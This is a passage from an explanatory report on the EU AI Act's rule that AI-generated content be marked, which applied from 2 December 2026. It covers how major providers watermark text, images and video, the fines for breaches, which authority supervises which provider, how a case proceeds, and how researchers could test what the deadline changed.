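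OpenAI leaves developers to turn on its watermark themselves. Suppose a travel company has sold a holiday-planning chatbot built on an OpenAI model since spring 2026. The company is the chatbot's provider, so it had to turn on the watermark by 2 December or find another way to mark the text. If it overlooked the announcement, it may now be breaking the law even though a suitable watermark was available. Anthropic's customers run less risk of this because Anthropic applies its watermark at the model level by default.

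OpenAI also watermarks ChatGPT and Codex text only for eligible users in the EU (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*), while Anthropic marks text worldwide. Europeans will therefore still come across unmarked ChatGPT text generated in the United States.

The October plan gave OpenAI enough time to meet the December deadline, but it does not prove that the watermark was in place by then. OpenAI said it would give researchers access to its text detector first, whereas the Code's list of eligible users also includes regulators, journalists and fact-checkers. It is also unclear whether OpenAI was watermarking video by December, because the Sora file in the September upload test had signed metadata but no SynthID watermark.

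### Google, Meta and the companies that did not sign

Google probably needed the extra time least because it had watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. Information Age reported in August that SynthID was in most of Google's AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Marking most output does not satisfy Article 50(2), so even Google may have had gaps to close. It also has more kinds of output to mark than Anthropic, whose Claude models do not generate audio or video.

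Meta put invisible watermarks and metadata in photorealistic images from its Meta AI assistant before the duty began, as the Future of Life Institute noted in 2025. The Reuters test showed that heavy cropping could still defeat the watermark.

Meta, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the provider section of the Code, which commits them to watermarking longer texts as well. Their signatures do not show which of their products carried marks on 2 December.

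A missing signature is equally weak evidence that a company does not mark its content. On 18 November the European Commission's list of signatories did not include xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, Amazon, Adobe or the voice generator ElevenLabs. But files from xAI's Grok and from Adobe carried valid signed metadata in the September upload test. Stability AI was building watermarks into some of its models in early 2025, according to the Maastricht researchers. Amazon's cloud service delivers Claude's text with Anthropic's watermark.

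### What was known on 2 December

The marking duty began to apply to older systems when the transition period ended, but there was no immediate evidence of who complied. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reminded companies that the marking deadline had arrived on the same day as the ban on nudifier systems. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), a Polish report published that day, stated that providers of all generators covered by the law now had to mark their output. Neither included a test of any generator.

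The four-month transition period gave Anthropic time to extend its text watermark to older models, and OpenAI time to release one and schedule it for ChatGPT. It probably made less difference for images from the largest companies, since Google, Meta and OpenAI had added watermarks before August. Its effect on smaller providers is unknown. They matter because a person who wants an unmarked picture needs only one generator with inadequate marking, and the 2025 audit found 31 among the 50 it examined.

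### How large a fine can be

A provider that breaks Article 50(2) risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the limit is the lower of the two.

The Omnibus extended the more lenient rule to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business but still face similar administrative burdens. Jarovsky notes that the rule applies to them for marking breaches but not for breaches of the nudifier ban. The table applies the rules to four invented companies.

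| Company | Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | €10 million | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | €3 million |
| Large company | €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
| Very large company | €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |

Without the change, the small mid-cap's maximum would have been €15 million, five times as much.

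These figures are maximums, and penalties must be proportionate as well as dissuasive. The Act also provides for warnings and other non-monetary measures. A provider whose watermark fails after an unusual edit is therefore unlikely to face the same penalty as one that never tried to mark anything.

### Who supervises which provider

The Omnibus divides supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. It is also responsible for systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that themselves qualify as one. The European Parliament and Council of the EU justified the second rule by citing the reach of these platforms and the harm they could cause.

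| Situation | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| OpenAI does not mark text in ChatGPT | AI Office |
| xAI does not mark pictures that Grok makes inside X | AI Office |
| A travel company does not mark text from a chatbot built on another company's model | National authority |
| A newspaper does not label a deepfake | National authority |
| An EU agency does not mark text from its own generator | European Data Protection Supervisor |

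The AI Office's role has exceptions, including AI in products with their own safety laws and some systems that police forces or banks provide. A developer of a specialised generator, such as one that only clones voices, may also fall under a national authority if its model does not count as general-purpose.

This division puts the best-known generators under one supervisor, but thousands of smaller products depend on national authorities, and many governments were slow to prepare. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be their single contact point, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a briefing from the European Parliament's think tank cited by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). In Poland, whose government had fought hardest against postponing the marking duty, iMagazine warned in August that companies faced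 a period of legal uncertainty.

The duty applies even in countries that are late to prepare, but two companies with the same fault could be treated differently depending on the country and on who built the underlying model. In the meantime, deployers may have to check for themselves. The law firm Morgan Lewis, which Yicai quotes, advised them to ask suppliers how they marked content and whether they were relying on the transition period.

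### From a complaint to a penalty

Anyone can complain to the AI Office about a system it supervises, and the Office can act on its own initiative. A national authority that has good reason to suspect such a system can ask the Office to step in. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, so a request sent on 2 December might not get an answer until early April 2027.

The Omnibus sets out the AI Office's powers in the new Articles 75a to 75c. A case over missing marks could proceed as follows:

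1. The AI Office asks the provider for information. The provider may ignore a simple request, but not a formal decision ordering it to answer.
2. If there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, the Office can open an investigation and must notify the provider.
3. It can inspect offices, copy records, question staff and order the provider to give access to the system and explain how it works.
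4. The provider can offer commitments, for example to add a watermark by a certain date. If the Office accepts them, they become binding and the case ends, but the Office can reopen it if the provider breaks its word or gave false information.
5. Otherwise the Office sends its preliminary findings, so that the provider can respond, and may then adopt a decision that the provider has broken the law.
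6. The decision can include a fine and order the provider to comply within a reasonable period.

If the provider still does not comply, the AI Office can impose a further penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily turnover. For the company in the table with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day. The Office can also restrict the sale of a system or have the system withdrawn from the market, after notifying the national authorities concerned. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

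With its power to demand access, the AI Office could answer questions that Nemecek and colleagues believe outsiders cannot, such as how Anthropic assigns its secret keys. It can order a provider to explain its system and can appoint independent experts to help. But it is only required to publish the main content of its formal decisions, so the public might never learn the results of an inspection that did not lead to an investigation.

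Under the Omnibus, the AI Office's checks on generators inside large platforms are to start from the risk assessments and audits that the platforms already carry out under the Digital Services Act, although the Office keeps its own powers to investigate. It may use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees.

How actively the AI Office will use these powers depends partly on its staff. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure. The European Commission plans to monitor signatories mainly for adherence to the Code (*How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, 2026), which should save effort because officials can compare a company's practice with a known list of measures.

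### Whether anyone has opened a case

Neither Jarovsky nor iMagazine mentioned an investigation or a fine over marking on 2 December. This does not prove there was none. The AI Office must notify a company when it opens an investigation, but the Omnibus does not require it to tell the public until it reaches a later decision, such as accepting commitments, finding a breach or closing the case without finding one. National authorities follow their own procedures.

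The agenda for the AI Board's meeting on 17 September included enforcement priorities, recent AI incidents and the new transparency duties. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, saw signs of active enforcement in it and compared it to the plan of a regulator that already has cases to handle. Such an agenda would be just as normal for authorities still deciding how to begin.

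Any case over an older system's failure to mark its output would also be very new, since the provider could not have breached Article 50(2) before 2 December. Enforcement could begin earlier for systems launched after 2 August. The AI Office has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day a continuing breach ends, so a provider that ignored the deadline could still be fined even if nobody acted in the first weeks.

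### What an earlier or later date would have changed

Parliament had wanted older systems to comply by 2 November 2026, and the Council by 2 February 2027. The dates when companies introduced their marks seem at first to show what difference the choice of deadline made.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Google watermarks text in Gemini | 2024 |
| OpenAI adds SynthID to images | 19 May 2026 |
| OpenAI adds SynthID to audio | 31 July 2026 |
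| OpenAI announces its text watermark | 5 October 2026 |
| Anthropic's target for completing three models' watermarks on Amazon's cloud service | 10 November 2026 |
| Anthropic completes marking for four older models | Between mid-November and 3 December 2026 |

On this schedule, Anthropic would have missed a November deadline for several models. But companies plan their work around the deadline they have, so Anthropic might have finished a month earlier if the law had required it, or taken until February if the law had allowed it. Finishing shortly before the deadline doesn't show whether the company needed all four months or started late.

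Comparing similar generators launched shortly before and shortly after 2 August would provide better evidence. If most of the newer ones had working marks at launch, the missing guidance cannot have made marking impossible, although adding marks to an existing product might still take longer. The comparison could be distorted if companies brought launches forward to gain the extra time. Researchers could reduce this problem by focusing on products whose launch dates were fixed before the May deal.

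Repeating the Maastricht audit with the same 50 generators would show how much providers' marking has changed since 2025. The researchers should apply both the original criteria and the Code's stricter two-layer rule, since otherwise a change in the standard could look like a change in behaviour. A second round in February 2027 would help assess the Council's date. If many generators that were unmarked in December had marks by then, and no authority had intervened, a longer transition period would have matched those providers' pace. If the same generators were still unmarked, two more months would probably have made little difference.

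Dated image files that users saved in September, October and November can also reveal when each generator began to mark its output, because an original file keeps the metadata and watermark it was created with. Researchers with access to a text detector could do the same with old chatbot answers. The results would show whether providers added marks steadily after August or mostly in the last weeks before 2 December. A late rush would suggest that the deadline influenced providers more than the time it gave them.
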